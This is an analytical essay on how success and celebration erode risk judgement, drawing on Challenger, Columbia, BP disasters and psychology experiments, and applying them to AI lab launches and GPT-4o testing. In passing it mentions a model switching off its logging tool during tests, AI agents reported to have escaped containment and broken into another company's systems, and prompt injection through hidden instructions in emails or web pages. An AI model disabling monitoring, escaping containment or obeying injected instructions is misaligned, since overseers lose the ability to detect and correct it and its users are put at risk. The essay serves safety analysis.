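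One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on the joints. When a parachute failed, a reusable booster sank and NASA lost a lot of money, whereas the burnt rings had not cost much. He paid more attention to the expensive problem, which he could have done without believing that the rings posed little danger.

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only one objected to its argument. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had fought hardest against the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." She had also played down his July 1985 memo warning of catastrophe, because in her view he was using an official category that NASA applied to more than 700 parts. But Boisjoly begins the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, by saying he is writing to make sure that management is "fully aware" of the problem. He would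 hardly have needed to tell a vice president that if he were only citing a category, so he was probably more alarmed than Vaughan allows. NASA's papers are therefore very good evidence of what the organisation accepted, but weaker evidence of what each person privately feared.

### The night before the launch

The forecast for 28 January 1986 was far colder than for any earlier launch. Thiokol's engineers did not want to fly below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the joint temperature on the coldest flight so far. On that flight, a year earlier, hot gas had passed the first O-ring in a joint and reached the second. The engineers saw then that they needed to test how cold affects the rings, but nobody hurried because such weather seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

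According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), from the inquiry into a later Shuttle disaster, 34 people in three places argued by telephone from 8:45 until 11:15 that evening. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night NASA wanted proof that it was unsafe. Boisjoly had no figures and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers went off the line to confer, voted without their engineers, and withdrew the recommendation to wait. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke.

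Vaughan points out that fifteen working engineers took part, and that the Commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch. The others had favoured it and never testified. Most retellings leave out this split among the engineers and describe a dispute between managers and engineers.

Boisjoly could have found a number in the flight record. The Commission's table gives the temperature and the damage for 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters. Hot gas had marked at least one joint between the cases on all four flights below 65 degrees, but on only three of the 19 warmer flights. The higher leak-test pressure does not explain the difference, because among flights after that change, hot gas had marked joints on all four of the colder flights and two of the eleven warmer ones. To see the pattern, an engineer had to compare the damaged flights with the undamaged ones,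 which until then had mostly served as reassurance. That comparison is much easier to think of for someone who already knows that cold was the danger.

### The Fourth of July

Early in this history, on 4 July 1982, President Reagan welcomed the shuttle *Columbia* back from its fourth flight at a large celebration at an air force base in California. According to the transcript in the Reagan Library's *July 4, 1982* (1982), he compared the landing to the golden spike that completed the first railway across the continent, and said the test flights were over. From the next flight, he said, the shuttles would be "fully operational, ready to provide economical and routine access to space". He then gave the new *Challenger*, on the back of a jumbo jet, permission to take off for Florida, and a band played "God Bless America".

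Both inquiries later criticised the label "operational". The Rogers Commission wrote that it wrongly suggested the routine of an airline. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the operational Shuttle an "illusion", and the organisational causes it listed included the mistake of treating the Shuttle as operational when it was still under development. According to the Board, NASA declared success so early because it wanted approval for a space station, which would have to wait while the Shuttle still counted as experimental, and because it was competing with Europe's new Ariane rocket for satellite launches.

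The label had practical effects. After the fourth flight, NASA put the needs of paying customers' cargo ahead of tests of the spacecraft. It aimed for 24 flights a year by 1989 but flew only nine in 1985. Planners had once expected to prepare a returned Shuttle in ten working days, but by the end of 1985 it took 67 days on average. NASA also flew two members of Congress and then, on *Challenger*, a schoolteacher.

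The ceremony is harder to blame for the burnt rings. Gas had first damaged one nearly eight months earlier, and NASA had kept flying. Five months after the ceremony, Marshall's managers moved the joint into a more serious category, so the celebration did not stop officials from recording a greater danger. The flight the President was celebrating also gave engineers no evidence about the rings, because NASA had lost that flight's boosters at sea. The speech probably mattered most as a public promise, like an announced launch date, because a promise the President makes on Independence Day is awkward to take back. NASA would have had both of its reasons for making that promise without a ceremony.

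### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end with the loss of the ship and its crew. He wrote in his appendix to the Commission's report that the answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and managers the lowest. If the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one.

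The engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 risk per flight was much closer than 1 in 100,000. By February 2003, NASA had flown 113 missions and lost two Shuttles. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights is about 31% at a risk of 1 in 100, but less than one in a million at 1 in 100,000. The 24 safe flights before *Challenger* was lost could not have shown which estimate was right, since the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is about 79% even at a risk of 1 in 100.

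These estimates fit the certainty trough, because the managers relied on the Shuttle and were further from the tests. They can also be consistent with Vaughan's finding that managers and engineers agreed, because people who sign the same form may have very different levels of risk in mind. An engineer who thinks an experimental rocket has a 1% chance of killing its crew can still vote to launch it, as can a manager who thinks the chance is negligible. Unanimous approval of a launch at an AI lab would also reveal little about what the people who approved it thought could go wrong.

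However, Feynman collected his figures after the accident. Engineers who had just seen a Shuttle break apart may have estimated a higher risk than they would have a month earlier, and some managers may have been defending their record. Nobody had asked both groups the same question after each successful landing, which would have shown whether success had widened the gap between their estimates.

### The same pattern at Columbia

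On 1 February 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, and its crew of seven died. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck a wing. The designers had not expected the tank to shed foam, but Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* reports foam damage on 79 of the 113 flights. NASA had come to regard the damage as a maintenance problem and called new cases "in-family", meaning they resembled what engineers had seen before. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the event as less serious than earlier losses of foam from the same place, and shuttle flights continued.

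*Columbia* is better evidence than *Challenger* that people had stopped worrying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for signs of growing concern about foam, like the memos Ray and Boisjoly had written about the rings, and found none. Even after the accident, the Shuttle's programme manager told reporters he doubted foam was the cause. Yet engineers at several NASA centres had reacted at once when they saw film of the strike, and had asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels. Years of safe landings had made ordinary foam losses seem harmless, but many engineers still recognised that this one was unusual.

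After the *Challenger* accident, NASA reorganised its safety offices and reviewed every critical part. The Board thought this effort had itself encouraged people to believe the system was safe. An AI company might make the same error if it announced a new safety framework as an achievement and its staff mistook the announcement for protection.

The second inquiry does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan recalls joining the Board's staff and writing a chapter of its report, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) credits her with most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. The facts about the foam do not depend on her work, but the two accounts are alike partly because she is an author of both.

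### Celebrating a safety record

In two industrial disasters, people celebrated a good safety record within hours of the explosion. On 23 March 2005, contractors at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, attended a lunch celebrating a period without a lost-time injury (one that keeps someone off work). They returned to trailers beside a unit that operators were restarting. The operators had overfilled a tall column with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid escaped through a vent and exploded, killing 15 people.

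On 20 April 2010, executives from BP and from Transocean, which owned the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*, flew to the rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a lost-time injury. They reached the drill floor on their tour while the crew was puzzling over a pressure test on the well, and then moved on. The crew later misread the test as a success. That night the well blew out, and 11 people died.

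Both records were probably genuine, but lost-time figures count personal injuries such as falls, burns and crushed fingers. They don't measure process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials and pressures under control. Gloves and tidy walkways prevent many injuries, but they don't repair a faulty instrument on a column of petrol. Small injuries are also common enough for a low count to be meaningful, while explosions are so rare that not having had one recently is little evidence that a refinery is safe.

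An AI lab could make the same mistake. Suppose it reduces the share of conversations in which its model gives harmful advice from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and celebrates. The improvement is real and worth celebrating, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model would switch off a logging tool, which the lab might see it do only a few times in a year of testing. Staff are probably less likely to make this mistake when they celebrate a record mathematics score, because nobody presents such a score as a measure of safety.

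There is no good reason to think that the celebration caused the explosion in either disaster. The contractors who went to the lunch in Texas City were not the people filling the column. On the rig, the executives' visit may have taken some of the senior crew's attention on a difficult afternoon, but the executives might also have noticed the trouble with the test if they had asked about the well. The celebrations are more useful as evidence of what management had been measuring for years.

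### From NASA to AI labs

Barkett and colleagues apply these lessons to AI companies. Besides *Challenger*, they study the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They find four mechanisms, including production pressure and false assurance from success. They argue that under enough pressure, the burden of proof moves to whoever wants to wait, as it did the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

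The third mechanism is structural secrecy. Operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to handling small faults informally instead of reporting them, so the people who could have connected these faults never heard about them. In an AI lab, the safety team may find a problem that the executives deciding on a launch never hear about. The last mechanism is weakened oversight. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the 737 MAX on behalf of the aviation regulator. AI companies go further by writing their own safety frameworks, running the tests and enforcing the results themselves. The paper also mentions an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their containment and broke into another company's systems.

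Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly conceptual, and they had far less evidence than Vaughan, who had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. Nobody outside an AI company has comparable records for a single launch. Barkett and colleagues relied on published policies, public statements by researchers who resigned, and earlier writing about competition in AI. They also note that AI researchers have thought much harder about such failures than NASA or Boeing had at a similar stage, but they doubt that awareness is enough.

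To distinguish drift from ordinary learning, which would also fit their evidence, they propose comparing successive versions of each company's safety framework. If a company is learning, its rules should change after new information about safety, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If it is drifting, its rules should loosen after a rival's move. This study would be useful, and outsiders could do it with public documents. But rivals now launch models so often that timing alone would prove little. If four competitors each release a model every six weeks, there is a launch every ten or eleven days on average, and nearly every revision will come soon after one. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to check whether loosening revisions cluster after launches more than tightening ones do. Even a clear result would concern competition, so to learn about celebrations, they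 would also need the dates of the company's own milestones and some record of how it marked them.

Barkett and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They report that the review found signs of normalization in all of these industries, which suggests that the problem is not peculiar to spaceflight. However, the review collected studies that had applied the idea of normalized deviance. Researchers who look for a pattern in a risky industry usually find some of it, and the review cannot show how often they would have found it in workplaces they had no reason to suspect.

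The security researcher Johann Rehberger made a narrower argument in 2025, which *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length. It concerns products that let a language model take actions after reading text from strangers. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the model may follow them. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their checks or stop having a person approve each action. Rehberger says they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

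His case is in one way worse than NASA's, because an attacker can wait until enough people have connected their bank accounts to a product, whereas the cold weather had nothing to do with how much a flight was worth. A first year without attacks may therefore reflect how little there was to steal more than how secure the product is. Willison worries that nobody will care until an attack does serious and visible harm. Both men offer arguments, though, and neither has measured how developers' opinions change as months pass without an attack.

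### What a collection of disasters cannot show

Inquiries start from disasters, so they can make a harmless custom look dangerous. Suppose nine out of ten companies that do dangerous work hold events to celebrate their safety records. Then about nine out of ten disasters will happen at companies that hold such events, even if the events make no difference. The timing at Texas City may also be a coincidence. By chance alone, a site that holds one safety lunch a month will have about one in twenty of its weekday accidents on the day of a lunch. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

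Feynman said that NASA had been playing Russian roulette, flying again because it had got away with it last time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board rejected the comparison because a person playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's staff thought they had analysed the danger and found it small. The correction is fair, but it makes the lesson more worrying for an AI lab, because people can't decide to stop gambling if they don't know they are doing it.

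A better comparison is within NASA itself. The same staff who accepted burnt O-rings and falling foam grounded the Shuttle, sometimes for months, when they found damaged wiring or a cracked fuel duct. Vaughan notes that NASA had postponed *Challenger*'s last launch three times and the preceding launch, of *Columbia*, seven times. The booster engineers had once started a two-month delay. All these people had seen the same successful landings, and most of them worked under the same schedule pressure. If success had simply made them complacent, they should have accepted the other faults too.

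NASA stopped flights for faults that could plainly destroy the shuttle, but kept flying with faults that were ambiguous, familiar and easy to live with. An AI lab's staff would probably also stop a launch, whether or not a celebration was planned, if their model had emptied a customer's bank account during testing. Four odd runs out of several hundred are much more like a slightly burnt O-ring.

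## Experiments and statistics on how success changes judgement

By January 1986, NASA had flown the Shuttle 24 times without losing one. If every flight has the same independent chance p of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24. Statisticians conventionally reject any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, which gives a rough upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7%. The record was therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of one in five, but it could not rule out one in ten. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights to bring the limit below 1 in 100, and it flew only 135 Shuttle missions in thirty years.

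How much a safe record should change a person's opinion also depends on what she believed beforehand. Suppose a newcomer to NASA thought the two extreme estimates of the risk per flight that Feynman collected, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, were equally likely. The probability of twenty-four safe flights is about 78.6% if the first estimate is right and 99.98% if the second is. She should weight her two beliefs by these probabilities, which lowers her confidence in the 1 in 100 estimate from 50% to about 44%. Averaged over both beliefs, her estimate of the danger on the next flight drops from 0.50% to 0.44%. It would take about 293 safe flights to lower her confidence in the 1 in 100 estimate to 5%.

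The calculation is too favourable to an AI lab because it assumes that every launch tests the same thing. Shuttle flights differed in weather and cargo, but their boosters were much the same. A lab that releases a new model has often changed the model's size, training and tools. A crude way to allow for this is to count each launch for 10% less than the one after it. Twenty-four clean launches then count as about nine, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 11.7% to about 28%. However long the record grows, the limit never falls below about 26%, because the discounted launches never add up to more than ten. The 10% is arbitrary, and the new model may be safer than the old ones if the lab has learned to test better, but either way the old launches are weaker evidence about it.

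The calculation also assumes that people notice failures. A rocket explosion is obvious, but a model may write subtly faulty code for months before anyone traces the damage. If a lab notices only half of its serious failures, 24 apparently clean launches are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 23%.

### How success changes an organisation

In a 1988 article on *Challenger*, the management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued that success can raise the risk itself. After each good result, managers see opportunities to save money or time, and engineers try to learn from experience which precautions they can do without. Starbuck and Milliken called this fine-tuning and thought it would continue until something broke.

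Their argument explains how risk can grow while a lab's record stays spotless. Suppose a lab's first launch carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the lab doubles the risk after every success by cutting tests and reviews. The first seven launches still have about an 88% chance of all going well. If they do, the staff approach the eighth with a perfect record and a risk of nearly 13%. Each cut may have looked sensible at the time, since many precautions are useless and a lab that never dropped any would never finish testing. But the staff can't tell from a safe launch whether the last precaution they dropped was useless or vital.

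One disaster can't show how often organisations behave like this. In *Failing to learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied a whole industry, the organisations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. They examined whether an organisation's past successes or its past failures did more to improve its later launches. The industry suits this question because its failures are "high profile and hard to conceal" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

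Madsen and Desai found that organisations learned more from their failures than from their successes, and forgot what they learned from success faster. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a later review, reports that an organisation's chance of a successful launch rose with the number of its earlier launches that had failed.

People may learn less from success partly because they put less effort into studying it. After *Columbia* broke up, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business, but nobody does that after a safe landing. If this is the explanation, success can teach less without dulling anyone's judgement, because it leaves people free to start on the next project, and a party encourages them to do so.

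Statistics of this kind can mislead, though. Suppose eight companies each make three launches, every launch has a 50% chance of success, and each of the eight possible sequences of results occurs once. Two companies have no launches after a failure, because they either never fail or fail only on their last attempt. If we calculate the share of launches immediately after a failure that succeeded for each of the other six, the average of those shares is 58%, although no company has learned anything. The distortion comes from giving every company equal weight, however few launches it made after a failure, and it shrinks as the records get longer. Some of the launch organisations made hundreds of attempts, so the distortion is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it would affect a researcher who repeated the study on a handful of AI labs.

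The review contrasts the launch statistics with interviews by Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard. Executives told her that perhaps 2% to 5% of the failures in their companies deserved blame, but that their companies treated 70% to 90% as if they did. People who expect blame hide what went wrong. This is easier for an AI engineer, who can leave four odd runs unreported, than for a rocket engineer after an explosion.

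In a study published in 2000, Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith followed American airlines and trucking companies over ten years in which the government stopped controlling their routes and prices. The companies that had done best before the change were the most likely to keep their old strategies afterwards, which hurt their performance. The researchers then had volunteers run a company in a business game whose conditions suddenly changed. Again, the more successful players stuck to what had worked before.

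The researchers also asked the players what they were thinking. Successful players were more satisfied with their results and surer that their strategy was right, and they sought less information from critics. The last finding is the most relevant to how much attention people pay to safety. A team leader who has just had a successful launch may never form an opinion about the four runs because he doesn't ask the engineer what worries her.

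Still, the companies in the study had years of good results, not a single milestone, and they misjudged their markets rather than a physical danger. Keeping a strategy that works is usually right. It hurt these companies because conditions had changed and they were slow to notice. An AI lab is in that position whenever a new model can do things that its old tests were not designed to catch.

### Near misses and felt risk

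Success is most misleading when it comes from luck. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Short of time, the manager had skipped a review by colleagues and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Some participants read that the mission then went smoothly. Others read that the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the craft could still send back its data because the sun happened to be in a favourable position. The rest read that the sun was in the wrong position and the mission failed.

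The participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose spacecraft had no trouble, but they rated the manager who lost the craft clearly differently. Yet all three had made the same decisions, and the lucky manager's case included plain evidence that the flaw was real. People at NASA judged the managers the same way the students did, which makes the result harder to dismiss as a beginner's mistake.

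Psychologists call the tendency to judge a decision by its result outcome bias, and the evidence for it is fairly good. In a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people judged a surgeon's decision to operate more favourably if they read that the patient had lived, although they knew the odds the surgeon had faced. The experiment had only 20 participants, but FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists a 2023 replication by Aiyer and colleagues as successful. Participants in the replication showed the bias even though they said that outcomes should not affect their judgement. Professionals may be prone to it too. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports research suggesting that outcome bias distorts what pilots learn from close calls.

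Rating a fictional manager has no consequences for the rater, so Dillon and Tinsley also had people make a risky decision themselves. Students operated a simulated Mars rover and chose each day whether to drive, with the payoffs explained in advance. The materials published with the paper show that all the students saw the same failure data. The only difference was that one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near misses.

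In a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article, Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described an experiment in which students decided whether a rover should drive on despite a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm. Such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels, so driving on carried a risk of about 38%. About three-quarters of the students who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who didn't know this.

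The extra paragraph could have influenced students by giving them evidence that the risk was lower, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this was not the main explanation. People with near-miss information felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Lowering it would have been reasonable for a student who doubted the 40% figure. Suppose she thought the true chance of damage in a storm was equally likely to be 40% or 10%. She would put the risk at 25% before hearing about any storms. After learning that the rover had survived three, she should put it at about 17%, and might reasonably drive on.

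A questionnaire that asks AI researchers only for probabilities could miss a change in how they perceive risk. An engineer could sincerely estimate a risk at 5% on both Monday and Friday, even though it had stopped bothering her by Friday. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people estimate probabilities by following rules, while their feelings about risk come from association, so a week of applause might change the feeling without changing the estimate. Training in statistics might then protect researchers less than expected, because their arithmetic was never wrong. A survey of risk perception would need to ask what researchers would do as well as what odds they would give, for example whether they would approve the launch today or how many more days of testing they would want.

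A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they see it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling, and included participants with real experience of such hazards. When people saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen (a "resilient" near miss), they underestimated the next danger and took more risk. When they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near miss), they took more precautions. *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, stresses that these are mostly ways of seeing the same event. It argues that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely treat a near miss as a warning before anything bad has happened.

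Small details of a near miss can change how people respond to it. In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), participants facing a hurricane took fewer precautions if they knew of an earlier storm that had done no harm. An earlier near miss with obvious bad consequences did not have this effect. General appetite for risk was the same in every group, but participants who had heard about the harmless storm were more optimistic, which explained why they took fewer precautions.

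Real evacuations are more complicated. Dillon recounts in *Close encounters* that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. They did not find the "cry wolf" effect they were looking for, in which people who had left for nothing would ignore the next warning. Besides their memory of the storm that missed them, residents had official orders, neighbours and television reports to consider.

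The engineer could describe her four runs in two ways, both true. She could tell colleagues that the tests caught the model switching off its logging tool, as tests should, and they would feel that the system worked. Or she could tell them that the testers happened to be watching that tool, and that nobody would have known if the model had switched off a different one. The first account is more likely to be told during celebration week because it is much easier to fit into a speech thanking the testers.

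Participants in these experiments knew about the near miss because the experimenters told them, whereas most people at a launch party hear only that the model did well. Those people may misjudge the danger even if they are unbiased, and the experiments don't measure how many would be alarmed if they knew the whole story.

### Good feelings about a technology

Hearing good things about a technology can make it seem less dangerous. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this by having people read short texts that described either the benefits or the risks of technologies such as nuclear power as high or low. Information about either one changed how readers judged the other. Across the ratings, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.74, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. These experiments provided the main causal evidence for the affect heuristic.

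The result was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to −0.30, so the true relationship could have been anywhere from rather weak to close to perfect. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with larger samples and stricter analysis. They again found a strong negative relationship, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. This exception hardly matters for a lab, because milestone celebrations focus on what a new model can do.

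Another of Finucane's experiments suggests that feeling is a more likely explanation than sensible reasoning, though either could lead readers to judge this way. Someone who learns that a technology is very useful may assume that companies have spent a lot on making it safe, or that regulators would have banned it if it were deadly. But the less time people had to answer, the more strongly they associated high benefit with low risk, as one would expect if they couldn't consider the two separately and relied on a general impression. The same could happen to staff in the last week before a launch, when they are also short of time.

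Expertise does not seem to remove the effect. Paul Slovic, one of Finucane's co-authors, and his colleagues found the same inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit when they surveyed members of the British Toxicological Society. But a toxicologist rating a long list of chemicals must judge most of them quickly. An AI researcher who has spent a year working with one model knows it in much more detail, and may be less easily swayed by a keynote.

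### Good moods

The texts in these experiments were about the technology, but Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky showed in 1983 that an unrelated story can also change people's estimates of danger. Their participants read a brief newspaper-style report and later estimated how many people die each year from various causes. A report of a tragic death raised the estimates for all kinds of risks. To the researchers' surprise, a report of a fatal stabbing raised the estimate for murder no more than the estimates for natural disasters. A happy story lowered all the estimates by a comparable amount.

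To detect the effect of mood inside a lab, a questionnaire on the morning after a launch could ask about the risks of floods, flu and car crashes as well as AI. If estimates for all of them had dropped, the cause would probably be mood, whereas a drop only in the estimate for AI would more likely mean that staff had drawn a conclusion from the model's success, rightly or wrongly. The questions about floods would take almost no effort to add, and few employees would have a reason to distort their answers.

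Good moods can also make people more careful. In a 1987 study subtitled *The person with a large canoe has a large worry*, Alice Isen and Nehemia Geva gave some participants a small gift to put them in a good mood. They then offered all the participants a bet, using chips that represented the credit they were earning by taking part, and asked for the lowest chance of winning they would accept. The cheerful participants accepted worse odds than the others when only a few chips were at stake, but when the stake was large they demanded better odds and reported more thoughts about losing. Isen and Geva argued that people in a good mood stood to lose that mood as well as their chips.

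The two results can both be true because the experiments measured different things. Johnson and Tversky asked people how common a danger was, while Isen and Geva asked how much danger they would accept. A good mood could lower both answers. Suppose that on the day of the party the engineer lowers her estimate of the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 4%, and the risk she is willing to accept from 3% to 2%. She would think the model safer than before but be just as opposed to releasing it. If a survey recorded only her estimate, she would look complacent.

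It isn't obvious what a happy executive would count as the large stake. If she thinks of a catastrophe, Isen and Geva's result suggests that she would become more cautious. If she thinks of losing the launch, the customers and the good mood, the same wish to protect what she has could push her to go ahead. Participants in the experiment could keep everything by refusing to bet, but at a lab racing competitors, refusing to launch also looks like a loss.

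Such moods are also hard to produce on demand. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, prompting people with a positive or negative experience had no systematic effect on the risks they chose, although participants who felt better took more risk. This correlation is weaker evidence that mood affects risk-taking than a successful manipulation would be, because people who feel better may also differ in other ways.

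The effects of small pleasures also fade quickly. In a 1976 field experiment, Isen and two colleagues gave people free stationery at home and then telephoned them with a request for help. The gift made people more willing to help, but the effect had mostly gone after about twenty minutes. A launch that ends two years' work surely affects mood for longer than free stationery does, but we can't assume that a party on Thursday affects decisions the next Wednesday through mood alone.

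### Invented rituals

Loyalty might last longer than mood. In 2017, Nicholas Hobson and colleagues tested whether a ritual can create loyalty where none existed. Randall Collins's theory implies that it can if the ritual absorbs people's attention. The researchers invented meaningless sequences of hand and body movements. In three of the four experiments, participants practised the movements at home for a week, and in the other they performed them once in the laboratory. The researchers then divided them into groups on trivial grounds and had them play games in which they could entrust money to members of their own group or another.

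The week of practice produced a modest bias towards people's own group, while the single performance produced none. Hobson and colleagues called the evidence for the idea mixed. The difference fits the guess that weekly demonstrations build more loyalty at an AI lab than an occasional party does. But people practised alone at home, without the shared mood that Collins thinks essential, so the experiments are a weak test of his theory. The gestures were also invented and had no history, whereas a launch gives people who have worked together for months a real achievement to be proud of. The effect in an AI lab could easily be larger than in these experiments.

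The participants also trusted their own group with money, and nobody asked them to judge a danger. The result applies to the engineer only if people who favour their group also become less willing to listen to a member who criticises its work. They might equally well listen to her more, because they trust her.

### From volunteers to AI researchers

None of these experiments tested the effect of a workplace celebration. The participants read stories, played games, received small gifts or practised gestures, and very few, if any, built AI systems for a living. Their moods were mild and the stakes were small. An AI researcher knows more than most of the volunteers did, has more money and reputation at stake, and works with colleagues who remember what she has said before.

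These differences could make the effects weaker or stronger in labs. A researcher who tests models every day has seen many of them fail, and may be harder to reassure than a student who has read one paragraph about a sandstorm. But a researcher may also own company shares that gain value when a model succeeds, which could make them easier to reassure, while the student had no financial stake in the rover. The near-miss effect seems the most likely to carry over, because it appeared among NASA staff and people with experience of the hazards, and because labs also see faults that end harmlessly. The effect of a passing good mood seems the least likely to matter, since labs usually decide to launch before they celebrate.

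The experiments tested success, praise for a technology, mood and ritual separately, so they also can't show what happens when all four occur together in the same week as a deadline. The effects could add up, or they could partly cancel out if a good mood made a team more careful when a lot was at stake while recent success made a loss seem unlikely.

A lab could run the missing experiment by holding two identical celebrations a few days apart, randomly choosing which employees go to the first, and sending everyone the same anonymous questionnaire in between. Both groups would have seen the same launch under the same deadline, so any difference in their answers would come from the celebration. With 100 researchers in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect by the standards of psychology. It would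 probably miss anything much smaller. The two groups would also talk to each other, and some people waiting for the second celebration might be annoyed enough to give gloomier answers. To detect this, the lab could ask everyone the same questions a week before the launch and again after both celebrations.

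## Insiders' accounts of launches at AI companies

No AI lab seems to have run an experiment on how celebrating milestones affects researchers' perception of risk. The closest substitute is accounts from people who worked on a launch. Most of the best-known insiders worked at OpenAI, and many had resigned by the time they spoke.

### The GPT-4o party

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, a model it released that May. The company had promised the White House a year earlier that it would test new models rigorously. It had also written a protocol for judging whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GPT-4o was the first big chance to use the protocol.

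According to the Post's story, which the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI's leaders set a launch date in May, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. Before the testing began, the company invited employees to a party for the model at one of its San Francisco offices. The testers completed the evaluations in one week, although some employees complained.

The Post's story relies on three people who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. One complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process." The Post does not give this person's job, so readers can't tell whether they ran the tests or only heard about them.

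OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively and held back some features for more safety work. One of these, the voice feature, was delayed until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*.

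A representative of the testing team, also anonymous, gave the Post a fuller defence, saying that a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitting that the timing had been "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The testers rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. They also warned the company's advisers that they would have little time to review the results. Afterwards, he said, the team told itself, "Let's not do it again", and Held promised more time in future.

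Both sides therefore agree that the launch date was set first and the tests had to fit it, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. The representative's admission is probably the best evidence in the story, because he was defending the tests and had good reason to call the timetable comfortable.

The case is good evidence that a fixed date can reduce attention to safety. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 200 test runs, and the team can study 200 runs a week. The team has about a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour in one week, and about a 98% chance in four. A short test can miss the behaviour even if everyone involved is as worried as before.

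The Post's account is not evidence that the party changed anyone's beliefs about the model. Employees reportedly expected GPT-4o to pass, but nothing suggests that the invitation had persuaded them. Many were dismayed that the company was treating its new protocol as an afterthought, and the person who complained about the party plainly hadn't been reassured by it. The invitation may even have made that person more worried about how OpenAI made decisions, without changing any estimate of what GPT-4o could do.

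The party didn't cause the deadline, since the leaders chose a launch date before somebody planned a party for it. An office party is also much less awkward to cancel than a product announcement. The fallback plan meant that a bad test result need not have cancelled either event, which might have made testers more willing to report such a result. But the plan could protect the public only from faults that testers found within a week.

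### "Feel the AGI"

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI!" at the company's 2022 holiday party, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic the following year. ChatGPT had come out on 30 November, so employees had a recent success to celebrate. Staff liked the phrase enough to turn it into an emoji for their internal chat.

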